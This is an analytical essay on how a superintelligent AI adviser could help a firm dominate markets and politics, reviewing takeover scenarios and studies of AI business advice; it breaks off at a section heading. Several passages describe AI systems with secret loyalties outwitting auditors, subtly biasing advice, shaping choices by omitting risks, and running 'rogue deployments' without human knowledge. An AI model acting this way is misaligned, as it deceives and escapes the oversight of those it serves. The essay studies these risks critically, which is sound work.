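# Superintelligent AI as a corporate adviser, and how a firm could come to dominate markets and society

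## What is the scenario, and which firm might come to dominate?

An AI adviser is an AI system that recommends decisions to a company's executives or board, whether or not it can also carry them out. Managers can already ask commercial chatbots about prices, hiring or acquisitions. A superintelligent AI is one that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including business strategy and politics. Experts do not agree that any existing system meets that standard. In the scenario, a company takes advice from a superintelligent AI, grows rich on it, and ends up with economic and political power that no rival, court or electorate can check.

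Such a company would have to grow a great deal. In *Extreme power concentration*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP. It still ranks AI-driven concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, partly because a small group with the best AI could carry out very large projects without having to persuade the thousands of people such projects need now.

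### Six steps from advice to power

Published scenarios differ in their actors and their pace, but the path from adviser to dominance comes down to six steps:

1. Adoption for profit: a firm takes on an AI adviser because it expects to earn more.
2. Better decisions: the advice beats what the firm's managers would have decided alone.
3. Delegation: leaders let more and more of the adviser's decisions take effect without human review.
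4. Reinvested gains: the firm spends the extra profit on whatever widens its lead, such as computing power, data, acquisitions or a better adviser.
5. Market power: the firm can hold prices above cost, or set terms, without losing its customers to rivals.
6. Political power: the firm turns its wealth into influence over the governments that could restrain it.

Each step needs something to be true that the step before it does not supply.

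In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) expect firms that refuse AI to lose to firms that adopt it, as a clothing maker with manual looms would lose to one with industrial looms. But once every firm uses AI, using it no longer gives any of them an edge. To give a firm an edge, an AI adviser has to outperform the firm's managers on business decisions that affect profit, not just on exam questions, and also outperform whatever the firm's rivals are using.

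A board could follow every recommendation an AI makes and still read each one first, so good advice alone does not lead to delegation. Hendrycks and colleagues tell an invented military story in which officers delegate under pressure. The officers ask an AI for plans, notice that its choices are reliably better than their own, and give it more influence. Then they reluctantly hand it control over retaliation, because human approval takes too long and they do not trust their adversaries to hold back. In a firm, the pressure would come mostly from cost. Suppose a manager's check costs $500 in salary and delay, and one check in a thousand catches a bad decision. If a bad decision loses $100,000, the check saves $100 on average, so the firm has reason to drop it. The firm should keep the check for a decision like a merger, where a mistake might lose $1 billion and the check would save $1 million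 on average. Firms are therefore likely to delegate small, fast, frequent decisions early and big ones late, unless leaders stop believing that their checks catch anything.

Next, the firm has to keep its gains and use them to extend its lead. This would create a feedback loop, in which each advantage helps the firm gain a larger one. Dividends, price cuts and fees to the AI company all weaken the loop by leaving less to reinvest. Diffusion also narrows the lead, as the leader's technology and methods spread to rivals through sales, copying, staff moves or theft. Whether the lead grows depends on which is faster, the feedback loop or diffusion. Delegation matters less here than its place in the list suggests, because a firm whose executives approve every decision can also reinvest its profits, though perhaps more slowly. Delegation affects who runs the dominant firm more than whether the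 firm comes to dominate.

Reinvestment can also make a firm big without giving it market power. Economists distinguish market power from market concentration, the degree to which a few firms account for most of the sales in a market. If a village has only two petrol stations, its petrol market is concentrated, but neither station has much market power if drivers can see both price boards. To gain market power, the leader must be hard to replace as well as large. Its customers must find it difficult to switch, and newcomers must be unable to buy or build an adviser of similar quality.

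80,000 Hours describes three routes to the last step, which could reinforce one another: using AI to seize control of existing institutions, growing rich enough to influence or bypass them, and making it harder for other people to understand what is happening. It concedes that today's powerful people would fight hard to keep their place, and that having very good AI does not automatically put anyone in charge of key institutions. So the firm would have to gain influence faster than the state becomes ready to use the tools it already has, such as taxes and competition law. The most extreme outcome is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, but a firm could do a great deal of harm with a much smaller lead.

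Moderate doubts about each link multiply. If each of the five links had a 70% chance of holding once the one before it had held, a firm would complete the whole chain about 17% of the time. At 90% per link, it would do so about 59% of the time. These probabilities are made up, and a truly superhuman adviser would probably raise all five together. Still, showing that every step is plausible is not enough to show that the outcome is likely.

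### Three candidates

Warnings about a dominant firm can have quite different firms in mind, and the evidence that counts for one may be irrelevant to another.

One candidate is an adopting firm, a company such as a retailer or a bank that uses an AI adviser in its own business. Rivals can usually buy the same adviser, so the firm needs something they lack, perhaps private data, an exclusive contract, or a willingness to reorganise around the advice while others hesitate. Ordinary business statistics can show whether early adopters pull ahead of competitors in profit and market share, and whether they stay ahead once those competitors have adopted too. If the gap closes within a few years, this candidate looks weak.

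The supplier is the AI company that builds the adviser. If it sells access, it will earn from every firm that adopts the adviser, whichever of them wins, and can raise its fee once they cannot manage without it. It could also keep its best system for itself and use it to enter its customers' industries or to build a better system.

At least one AI supplier already works for a time with better systems than it sells. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for 11 weeks and reported the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to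 2.8. The speed-up came from internal models that Anthropic had not released, three of which had finished training between July and October.

It is unclear how far that would take a firm towards dominance. A lead in AI research is not the same as a lead in retail or banking, and outsiders cannot check the finding properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. This suggests that Anthropic thinks rivals could copy its methods if they knew them. The supplier's advantage should be measured by the gap between the models it uses and the models it sells, and by how many months other laboratories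 take to close that gap.

In the remaining case, no single company wins. Many firms automate their management, each for sensible reasons, until the people nominally in charge cannot change course without losing to a competitor that does not. Hendrycks and colleagues support this picture with an argument from evolution. The biologist Richard Lewontin held that natural selection operates wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics, and spread at different rates. AI systems seem to meet all three conditions: developers build varied systems, they base the next generation on the successful ones, and some systems spread faster than others. Traits that help a system spread would then become common, including traits that make it hard to switch off, even if nobody wanted them. Hendrycks and colleagues argue by analogy, without measurements, and give little weight to human choice, although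 they also recommend safety regulation and public control, which would be pointless if people had no say in which systems survive. The proportion of business decisions that take effect unreviewed, and whether firms ever take back decisions they have delegated, would be better evidence of this case than market shares, since concentration could fall while human control was shrinking.

### Obedient advisers and advisers with their own aims

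Whichever firm comes to dominate, the harm can come from its leaders or from the adviser itself. In the first case, the leaders ask for power and the adviser does exactly what they ask. In the second, the adviser has aims of its own, which gradually come to direct the firm. The cases differ in the adviser's alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people it works for intend. Better alignment removes the danger from the adviser's aims, but it also gives ambitious leaders a more dependable tool.

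Leaders can abuse an obedient adviser even with full human review, because they are the reviewers. An adviser with its own aims has to get past review. It can do so if the firm has delegated the decision to it, or by shaping the choice through the options it presents and the risks it leaves out. There is some evidence that the worry about advisers with their own aims applies to existing systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) relays the conclusion that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge.

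An adviser could also be perfectly obedient to someone other than the firm using it, such as its supplier. 80,000 Hours describes AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to behave as intended while serving a particular person or small group. To the firm's board, such an adviser would look just like one with its own aims, but the remedy would be to check who trained it and for what purpose.

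### How near are current systems?

No adviser of the kind the scenario needs exists in late 2026, though AI is moving towards it quickly on some kinds of work. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. On METR's original chart that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's evidence and judged that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. AI is weaker at judgment, which is most of what a chief executive wants from an adviser. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The statistician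 Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found the doubling time robust but calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. People still lead the work inside the laboratories. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration*, estimates that its agents' success on research tasks worth two to four hours of human work rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%, with humans "still central". At Anthropic, by METR's account as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. The writer Naam,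 in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes data from inside OpenAI and Google as proof that AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply. He seems right about that, but OpenAI's estimated success rates at least doubled in seven months, which does not suggest that progress is stalling.

### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent ranking of AI risks. It used a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries considered 24 risks over three rounds. Power centralization ranked fourth on severity, with a mean of 3.47 out of 5, but the top three all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. On average, experts put the chance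 of it causing catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18% if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 11% if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. When all participants chose their top three concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

The 18% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%, and it comes only from the 80 of 272 experts who claimed knowledge of this risk. Saeri and colleagues caution that such people may be unusually worried about their own subject, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with a proven record do. The category is also much broader than dominance by a firm, since it covers concentration in any entity or group, including governments, as well as the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The study's definition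 of catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion as well as "authoritarian lock-in", so a monopoly that overcharged its customers by more than that could count as a catastrophe even if it governed no one.

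## How have writers described the path from adviser to dominance?

Nobody can observe a superintelligent adviser, so much of the writing about them consists of stories. Six of these follow companies from useful AI to a world in which AI or its owners make most of the important decisions. They are thought experiments. Because the writers chose the endings, the stories aren't evidence that those outcomes are likely, but they do show what each writer had to assume to reach that ending. Three begin with ordinary companies automating their management, and none of those ends with one firm in charge. In the other three, an AI developer keeps its best system for itself.

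### Companies that come to run themselves

The oldest story is Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), a blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. It starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the human race, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother at the end of the supply chain wants to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a superintelligent program for running businesses. Each replacement makes financial sense. Later an automated investment fund owns the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. The economy keeps growing, but hardly anyone benefits from the growth.

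Alexander himself raises the obvious objection that companies exist because somebody wants what they sell, and that anyone who traces their ownership back far enough should find human shareholders. He can imagine companies ceasing to serve people only by accident. A steel maker whose only goal is to get mining robots might trade forever with a robot maker whose only goal is to get steel. Or small errors might add up along a chain of companies. If each of a hundred companies met 99% of what the next one wanted, only about 37% of the original purpose would survive (these figures are illustrative, not Alexander's). He admits he doesn't know whether this could happen to a whole economy.

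Alexander's argument about regulation is stronger. Companies already look for loopholes in rules that cost them money, and a superintelligent company would be much better at finding them. It might also have no headquarters. He imagines a ride-hailing program that pays strangers in cryptocurrency to run it, so that a government could stop it only by arresting every driver and passenger. This way of avoiding regulation would work better for an app than for a battery factory, which a government can find and shut down.

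He does not expect any of this to happen. He thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems at an accelerating pace, would probably come before anyone could build an economy around the technology.

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, cites Alexander's post, but his story relies on competition rather than accident. In this story, the Production Web, several technology companies sell "management assistant" software that is very close to an AI adviser. It studies a firm's cash flows, workflows, messages and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it manage their staff directly, and firms that hold back fall behind. The most automated firms close deals fastest, so they trade more and more with one another, in materials, construction, utilities and robot-made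 goods, until their network needs nothing from outside. One of these firms builds an engineering version of the software, which improves the management version. Within a few years most of the firms have replaced all their human workers, who receive generous payouts.

For a long time people have little reason to stop the firms, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The firms deal in digital currencies, which leaves auditors without a paper trail, and even the firms' own boards cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". Competition authorities apply the consumer welfare standard, under which they check whether customers are worse off, and customers are doing very well. By the time people agree that the firms' real objectives have nothing to do with human welfare, everyone depends on the firms' factories, which are also well defended. The firms gradually use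 up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story again with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up. In a much faster version, automated trading organisations start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year. Every version ends the same way, which illustrates what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that reaches the same result whoever carries out each step. Similarly, a group walking to a restaurant will get there even if different people take turns at the front. If he is right, restraining one company would achieve little, because another would take its place.

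But Critch wrote all the versions, so their similar endings prove nothing. The outcome also depends heavily on regulators failing. The consumer welfare standard is a test for competition cases, so a company that drained a city's drinking water could still be breaking other laws, however cheap its goods were. Critch partly answers this in the version with automated banks, where countries with looser rules boom and stricter countries either relax theirs or lose importance. It is also unclear why firms would pursue objectives that kill their human shareholders, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has challenged Critch on this point.

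*A brief history of the automated corporation*, a fictional history that looks back from 2041, has a similar beginning and a much milder ending. In the mid-to-late 2020s, workers get used to consulting AI. Companies collect data on how they want tasks done and reorganise work into forms that software handles well. By the early to mid 2030s, they use specialised AI for advice on what to automate next. The first corporations without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. In the following years, many slow adopters go out of business because they cannot compete on price. Many of the survivors have a human board, some human workers and almost nobody in between. Nearly every country still requires human directors, but the directors increasingly get AI to do their work.

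In this scenario, firms that merely use AI do start to dominate. The biggest companies have the most data on which management practices work, so they are best placed to start new businesses, and "mega-corporations" begin to form. Regulators then break up the monopolies. They are bolder than before because a break-up reduces efficiency less than it once did, presumably since both halves of a divided company can run the same management software.

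On average, the automated firms cause less harm of the kind people can sue over than the human-run firms they replaced, but some still break the law systematically. After scandals in 2036, the US and the EU make providers of management AI liable for helping clients do so. Small providers then appear to serve firms that want less scrupulous AI, and go bankrupt when a client gets caught. Most regulators still adopt technology more slowly than the companies they regulate, partly because of well-organised lobbying, though Estonia is trying out automated regulators. A reader commenting on *A brief history of the automated corporation* imagined a harsher 2041, in which people need the latest AI to safely handle contracts that the latest AI wrote, and buying a system a few weeks out of date to save money usually costs more in the end.

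### One developer with a better AI

*The Last Invention of Man*, an extract from Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), describes the Omega team, a group inside a technology company that secretly builds an AI called Prometheus. The team focuses on making it good at designing AI systems, and within a day it has redesigned itself several times. That evening they put it to work on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where they earn more than two dollars for every dollar they spend on rented computing. Their money doubles every eight hours until they reach about $1 million a day, the most they can earn there without attracting attention. They consider playing the stock market but decide that selling products will pay better. Their animation business brings in $10 million a day within a month of its launch and over $100 million a day after three months.

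Prometheus remains an adviser on the big decisions throughout. The Omegas do not know how its aims will change as it improves, so they keep it off the internet and let it produce only messages and documents. They give up the market for computer games, because selling them would mean running its code unconfined on players' machines. People carry out the plans it writes. Scientists at many sites receive its research reports, believing that colleagues elsewhere wrote them, and within two years they build better computer hardware than any before it. The team keeps that hardware to itself, while companies it secretly owns bring out new batteries, drugs and robots.

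The political part begins within a year of the launch of Prometheus, with free news channels that carry no advertising and lose money on purpose. The channels first work to earn people's trust. About two years after the launch, they start building support for an agenda of democracy, tax cuts, free trade and other popular causes, most of which also weaken the state. Meanwhile, Omega-controlled companies pay for schools, health care and community jobs, until their joint charity has a larger budget than all the world's governments combined.

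Tegmark uses a calculation to explain why the public goes along with this. The poorest half of humanity had earned only about 4% of global income, so the Omegas' companies could win them over with a modest share of their profits. Doubling those people's incomes would cost another 4% of global income. If global income is about $100 trillion a year, that is $4 trillion a year, roughly a hundred times what the animation business earns at $100 million a day. One very successful company could not pay that much, so the Omegas have to dominate most other industries first.

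They also have to do so without anyone noticing who owns the companies, and before another laboratory builds its own Prometheus. This is probably the hardest part of the story to believe. In *Prometheus Wired*, a review of the book, Impett writes that Tegmark insists Prometheus would escape its makers' control sooner or later.

Apex AI, the fictional company in the story by 80,000 Hours, has a much smaller lead and no need to hide. In 2029 its AI becomes as good as human scientists at AI research, which sets off an intelligence explosion. Competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. The US government fears falling behind China, so it puts all American AI development under a classified council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

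Three votes out of nine cannot carry a decision, so Apex's power comes mainly from the advice. By 2032 its systems subtly favour its interests, and less advanced models cannot detect the bias. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with another developer, Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The council's economic models forecast economic collapse and a Chinese lead, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the US economy has tripled, which implies growth of about 20% a year for six years, and executives at Apex and Paradox steer every major decision through risk assessments and recommendations. They could seize the council openly but do not need to. 80,000 Hours calls the scenario "very stylised".

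Kastner (2025), in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, imagines power concentrated even more narrowly, in a single person. He wrote the story with the AI Futures Project, the group behind a set of fictional forecasts called AI 2027. In the summer of 2027, the chief executive of OpenBrain, an AI company, fears that the government will push him aside and secretly makes the company's AI loyal to himself. The president soon sets up an oversight committee and strips him of his special access, but too late, because the AI that influences the committee is already working for him.

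OpenBrain is only three to six months ahead of its American rivals. In early 2028 the committee and the AI persuade the government to pool the country's AI computing power in one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China, and the rivals lose their independence. The rivals' leaders demand an audit of OpenBrain's AI, but the AI outwits the auditors. It then writes the chief executive's speeches, tilts social media in his favour and quietly sabotages his opponents. His ally wins the presidential election that year, and the chief executive ends up ruling from behind the scenes, with the president as a figurehead.

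Kastner explicitly assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they intend, but that nobody can reliably check which goals it has. He also assumes that one company and one country hold a commanding lead, and that the chief executive wants power and acts when he has the chance to gain it. Kastner concedes that without a reliable check, it is hard to see how developers could be sure they had set the AI's goals correctly. He also thinks the assumption that they can set them may well be false.

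The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI itself does not take over. For someone who thinks an AI takeover is 50% likely, the overall chance would be half that, between 1% and 10%. The guesses cover any route to dictatorship, not just the one in the story, and Kastner says they would be higher if they included small groups. He gives no calculation for them, so they are best read as the opinions of a few people who think about the subject.

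Readers of the story questioned whether such gentle manipulation could work. One doubted that it could raise the odds of a chief executive becoming dictator more than tenfold, which would take odds of one in a thousand to only about one in a hundred. The reader also doubted that TikTok could have put a pro-Beijing candidate into power by adjusting what its users saw. Kastner replied that the AI could tailor its nudges to each person all over the internet, and that the chief executive already had power and prestige. He thought an AI only as politically skilled as the best humans might succeed if it was also extremely well informed and could coordinate its influence on everyone at once. The reader then accepted that an AI wildly better than people at politics could do it, but still doubted that a weaker one could. They disagreed about how far persuasion can go, and neither had evidence from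 an AI of that kind.

Kastner also points out that the plot is risky for the chief executive, because an AI that serves him looks the same from the outside as one that is using him and will turn on him later. He would have to be very sure of an AI whose goals he cannot inspect, which might deter some people from trying.

### What each outcome requires

The table compares the six stories on the assumptions that matter most to their endings.

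| Scenario | Who ends up dominant | Is the AI aligned? | How fast? | The leader's lead | What the state does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alexander's ascended economy | No single firm; automated companies trade with one another | No, companies pursue shareholder value at any cost | Gradually, perhaps over centuries | None needed | Tries to regulate and fails |
| Tegmark's Omega team | A secret team inside one company | It obeys while confined; its later aims are unknown | A media empire in months, world power over some years | Enormous and hidden | Loses money, functions and public loyalty |
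| Critch's Production Web | A network of automated companies | No | Years, or little more than one in the fastest version | None needed | Cannot keep track of the companies |
| *Looking back from 2041* | Nobody; large conglomerates form for a time | Mostly, with some systematic lawbreaking | About 15 years | Better management data | Breaks up monopolies and makes AI providers liable |
| 80,000 Hours' Apex AI | Executives of two AI companies | Yes, with the company's interests | Six years | Months at the start | Pools AI development, then relies on Apex's advice |
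| Kastner's OpenBrain | One chief executive | Yes, with him personally | About 18 months to the election of his ally | Three to six months | Oversees too late, then sidelines his rivals |

In these stories, every firm that wins lasting dominance builds its own AI. No retailer or bank becomes dominant by buying advice on the open market. The conglomerates of 2041 come closest, thanks to their private data, but regulators bring them down. To these writers, then, the supplier of the AI looks like a more serious candidate for dominance than the firm that adopts it.

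A lead of a few months would not normally be enough for one firm to dominate. It is enough for Apex and OpenBrain because the government, worried about China, merges the American projects and keeps the front-runner's AI at the centre of the merged project. Kastner accepts that a takeover becomes harder if several teams stay close together, although he suggests in a note that a company might also squeeze out its rivals by outbidding them for chips. The Omegas get no help from the state, and they need a lead so large that no competitor catches up for years. A single firm therefore seems to need either a huge private lead or a government that turns a small lead into a monopoly. It also needs an AI that does what its leaders want, and a public that does not find out in time. It does not need to delegate its big decisions to the AI, since the Omegas read the AI's advice and act on it themselves.

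Alexander and Critch start from assumptions nearly opposite to those in stories where one company dominates. Their bad endings require continued competition, which pushes companies to automate, and AI systems whose objectives drift away from what people want. Breaking up the largest company would not help, and could make the competition fiercer. Critch's story and the fictional history of 2041 start with similar software and differ largely in whether regulators can keep up, but neither is evidence of whether real governments could.

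Market power could also end up with a small group of firms even if good advice were available to everyone. In *The New AI Oligarchy*, a draft economic scenario, nearly everyone has a personal superintelligence for close to nothing. But 10 to 20 "superstar firms" in each major region, with perhaps one to three in each sector, still produce most of the new growth because individuals cannot match their scale.

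The six stories were also not written independently. Critch cites Alexander, Alexander helped write some of Kastner's story, and Tom Davidson, a researcher known for an argument about runaway economic growth, commented on both Kastner's story and the history of 2041. Several of the stories have regulators reacting too slowly, perhaps only because the writers have been reading one another.

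## How good is AI business advice so far?

All six of those stories assume that AI becomes very good at business, but real systems have a mixed record. A chatbot for business owners in Kenya may have helped successful ones but seems to have hurt struggling ones. An AI shopkeeper in San Francisco lost money until its makers improved its model and tools. But the best models have already outdone experienced managers at predicting which new products will attract money, a task that matters to boards.

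### What good advice is worth

Human consultants provide a benchmark for AI advice. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment that gave free consulting to large textile firms around Mumbai. It covered 17 firms with 28 plants, and the researchers randomly chose 11 of the firms to receive the full service. The firms averaged about 270 employees and $7.5 million in annual sales, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials. Their factories were often dirty and disorganised, and about 19% of the workers spent their time checking cloth and mending defects.

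Consultants spent a month assessing every plant, including those in the comparison group. They then worked for four months with the plants of the 11 chosen firms on 38 practices, such as keeping the factory floor tidy, analysing quality problems every day and rewarding workers for performance. These practices were already standard in American, European and Japanese factories. Defects fell by about half, and productivity rose by about 17% in the first year. The researchers estimated that each plant earned about $325,000 a year more as a result, or about 7% of the average plant's annual sales of roughly $4.5 million.

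The firms had apparently not adopted the practices earlier because they had never heard of them or did not expect them to be profitable. A cheap AI adviser could supply that missing knowledge well, since any good chatbot can list standard factory practices. But the consultants also spent about 75 days on each plant, much of it helping managers make the changes, which is far more than a chatbot does. These firms also had plenty of room to improve, so a well-run company would probably gain less from the same advice.

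*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that, nine years after the experiment, the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices but were still well ahead of the others. Few practices had spread from one firm to another. So a firm can keep a lead in management for years, even when the lead consists of textbook knowledge. This helps the case that a firm adopting AI advice could pull away from its rivals.

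Good management did not let the best firms take over the market, though. Badly run firms had survived alongside better ones before the experiment, and Bloom and colleagues think this was because the better firms' managers had too little time to expand and take business from the others. AI advice alone leaves that limit mostly in place. If an AI did the managers' work, it might remove the limit, and a 17% productivity advantage could then matter a good deal more.

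### When people choose which advice to follow

The closest AI counterpart to the Indian experiment took place in Kenya in 2023. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as fast-food stalls, poultry farms and car washes. Half of them could ask an AI adviser questions through WhatsApp. The adviser ran on GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, and answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a business training guide, which hardly anyone seems to have used. Monthly profits were mostly between $15 and $340. Four in five of the owners had never used generative AI before, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

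On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But in the study's later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, businesses that had been doing poorly at the start did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

Otis and colleagues analyzed the messages to find out why. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar suggestions, nearly two dozen each on average. The weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic advice to cut prices and spend more on advertising, which can easily lose money. The stronger ones chose changes that suited their business, such as a new detergent for a car wash or another source of power during blackouts. This analysis was exploratory, so the explanation is less certain than the gap itself.

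If it is right, the adviser's usefulness depended on the judgment of the person using it. Advice like that would widen the gap between well-run and badly run firms, as the scenario requires. Letting the adviser decide would not necessarily have helped the weaker owners, because it had suggested the price cuts in the first place. A better model might be better at picking suggestions that fit a particular business, or it might only make the wrong ones more persuasive. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and repeating the trial with a current model would show which has happened.

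Professional consultants had similarly uneven results with the same model. Fortune (2023) reported on an experiment with more than 750 consultants at BCG, a large consulting firm. Those with GPT-4 did 40% better than those without it on a creative task, inventing and marketing a new product, but 23% worse at working out how to fix a fictitious company from its performance data and an interview with its executives. The second task is much closer to what a chief executive would want from an adviser.

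Senior managers can go wrong in the same way. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chip maker Nvidia and asked them to predict the price a month later. Half could then ask ChatGPT questions, while the rest discussed their predictions with one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and more confident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious, and their forecasts improved.

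I would put more weight on the confidence than on the accuracy.

Everyone forecast the same share price over the same month, so the finding on accuracy rests on a single outcome. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the optimists would have been more accurate. The rise in confidence does not depend on how the price moved, and it is more worrying for a company because an overconfident board is less likely to check the advice it receives.

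A more recent experiment is much more favourable to AI, although it tests advice about AI rather than advice from AI. Kim, Kim and Koning (2026), in *Mapping AI into Production*, worked with 515 fast-growing startups. All got access to leading models and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also studied cases of companies that had reorganised their work around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The startups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue. Their demand for outside investment was 39.5% lower, and they wanted no more staff than the others.

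These are very large effects, but young companies often have little revenue to double. One startup in the ten-week programme went from no revenue to $40,000. The biggest gains also went to the top tenth of firms, so the typical startup gained less than the average. Still, firms with the same AI got very different results depending on whether they knew where to use it. A competitor could learn that fairly easily, since it took only a set of case studies, though competitors often don't bother, as the Indian textile firms showed.

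### Can AI pick winners better than managers?

Advising a small business partly requires knowing standard practices, while strategy depends more on choosing between uncertain bets. Researchers first tested AI's strategic judgment by comparing its opinions with those of experts. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) used data from a startup accelerator and a startup competition, and found that language models could generate and evaluate strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors.

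Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, asked several AI models to rank 120 business models, 60 written by AI and 60 from a competition. Single evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. When the researchers combined many evaluations, using different AI models, prompts and assigned roles, the rankings were close to those of human experts. A company could do this at little cost by asking the same question many times in different ways.

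Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested forecasts against actual results, since agreeing with experts is only useful if the experts are right. Their draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, used 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays for products in advance. All 30 had launched after the models' training data ended. The forecasters read anonymous summaries of about 500 words, which left out the money raised so far and any comments from backers, and predicted which projects would raise the most. The forecasters finished between 31 October and 2 November 2025, before anyone could know the results.

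Each model compared every pair of projects twice, with the order reversed the second time. The 346 managers each made three comparisons, which the researchers combined into one ranking. Three investors with business-school training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without any technology, while being filmed.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with the results | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
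| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering. The last column shows the total money raised by a forecaster's five highest-ranked projects, divided by the total for the five projects that raised the most. The draft gives two different figures for the best investor's pairs, 67% in one place and roughly 60% in another.

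The models clearly beat the managers at ranking projects, but the comparison with the best investor is closer. Gemini's lead in correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.063), and picking the best of about 20 models after seeing the results makes that model look better than it is. However, most of OpenAI's GPT-5 models scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result does not depend on one lucky model. The choice of model still matters, since Anthropic's Claude models came near the bottom of the AI ranking despite doing well on most common tests. When Csaszar and colleagues tried the models on another 26 projects, without human competitors, the scores were slightly lower and the best models mostly stayed near the top.

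The managers did surprisingly well at finding the big winners. An investor who backed their top five would have captured 85% of the available money, about the same as with a good model. But this measure depends heavily on the most successful project, which raised $481,926, about 41% of the top five's total. Anyone who missed it did badly, however well they ranked the rest.

The three investors were current students or recent graduates, not the best investors in the world. They also couldn't meet the founders or try the products, as an investor with real money at stake might. Csaszar and colleagues claim only that AI beat experienced people at one economically meaningful task, which seems fair. The models they used are now about a year old.

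AI forecasts well alone, but the executives who consulted ChatGPT made worse forecasts. A good forecaster isn't necessarily a good adviser, because the person taking the advice can misread it or overrule it in the wrong places. When Csaszar and colleagues averaged Gemini's ranking with the best investor's, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.67. They also cite a 2026 experiment by Kanis and co-authors, in which AI changed how broadly people thought about a strategic problem without necessarily improving their predictions. In another, by Camuffo and co-authors, the design of the software determined whether users examined its advice critically or accepted it passively.

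### AI in charge of a shop

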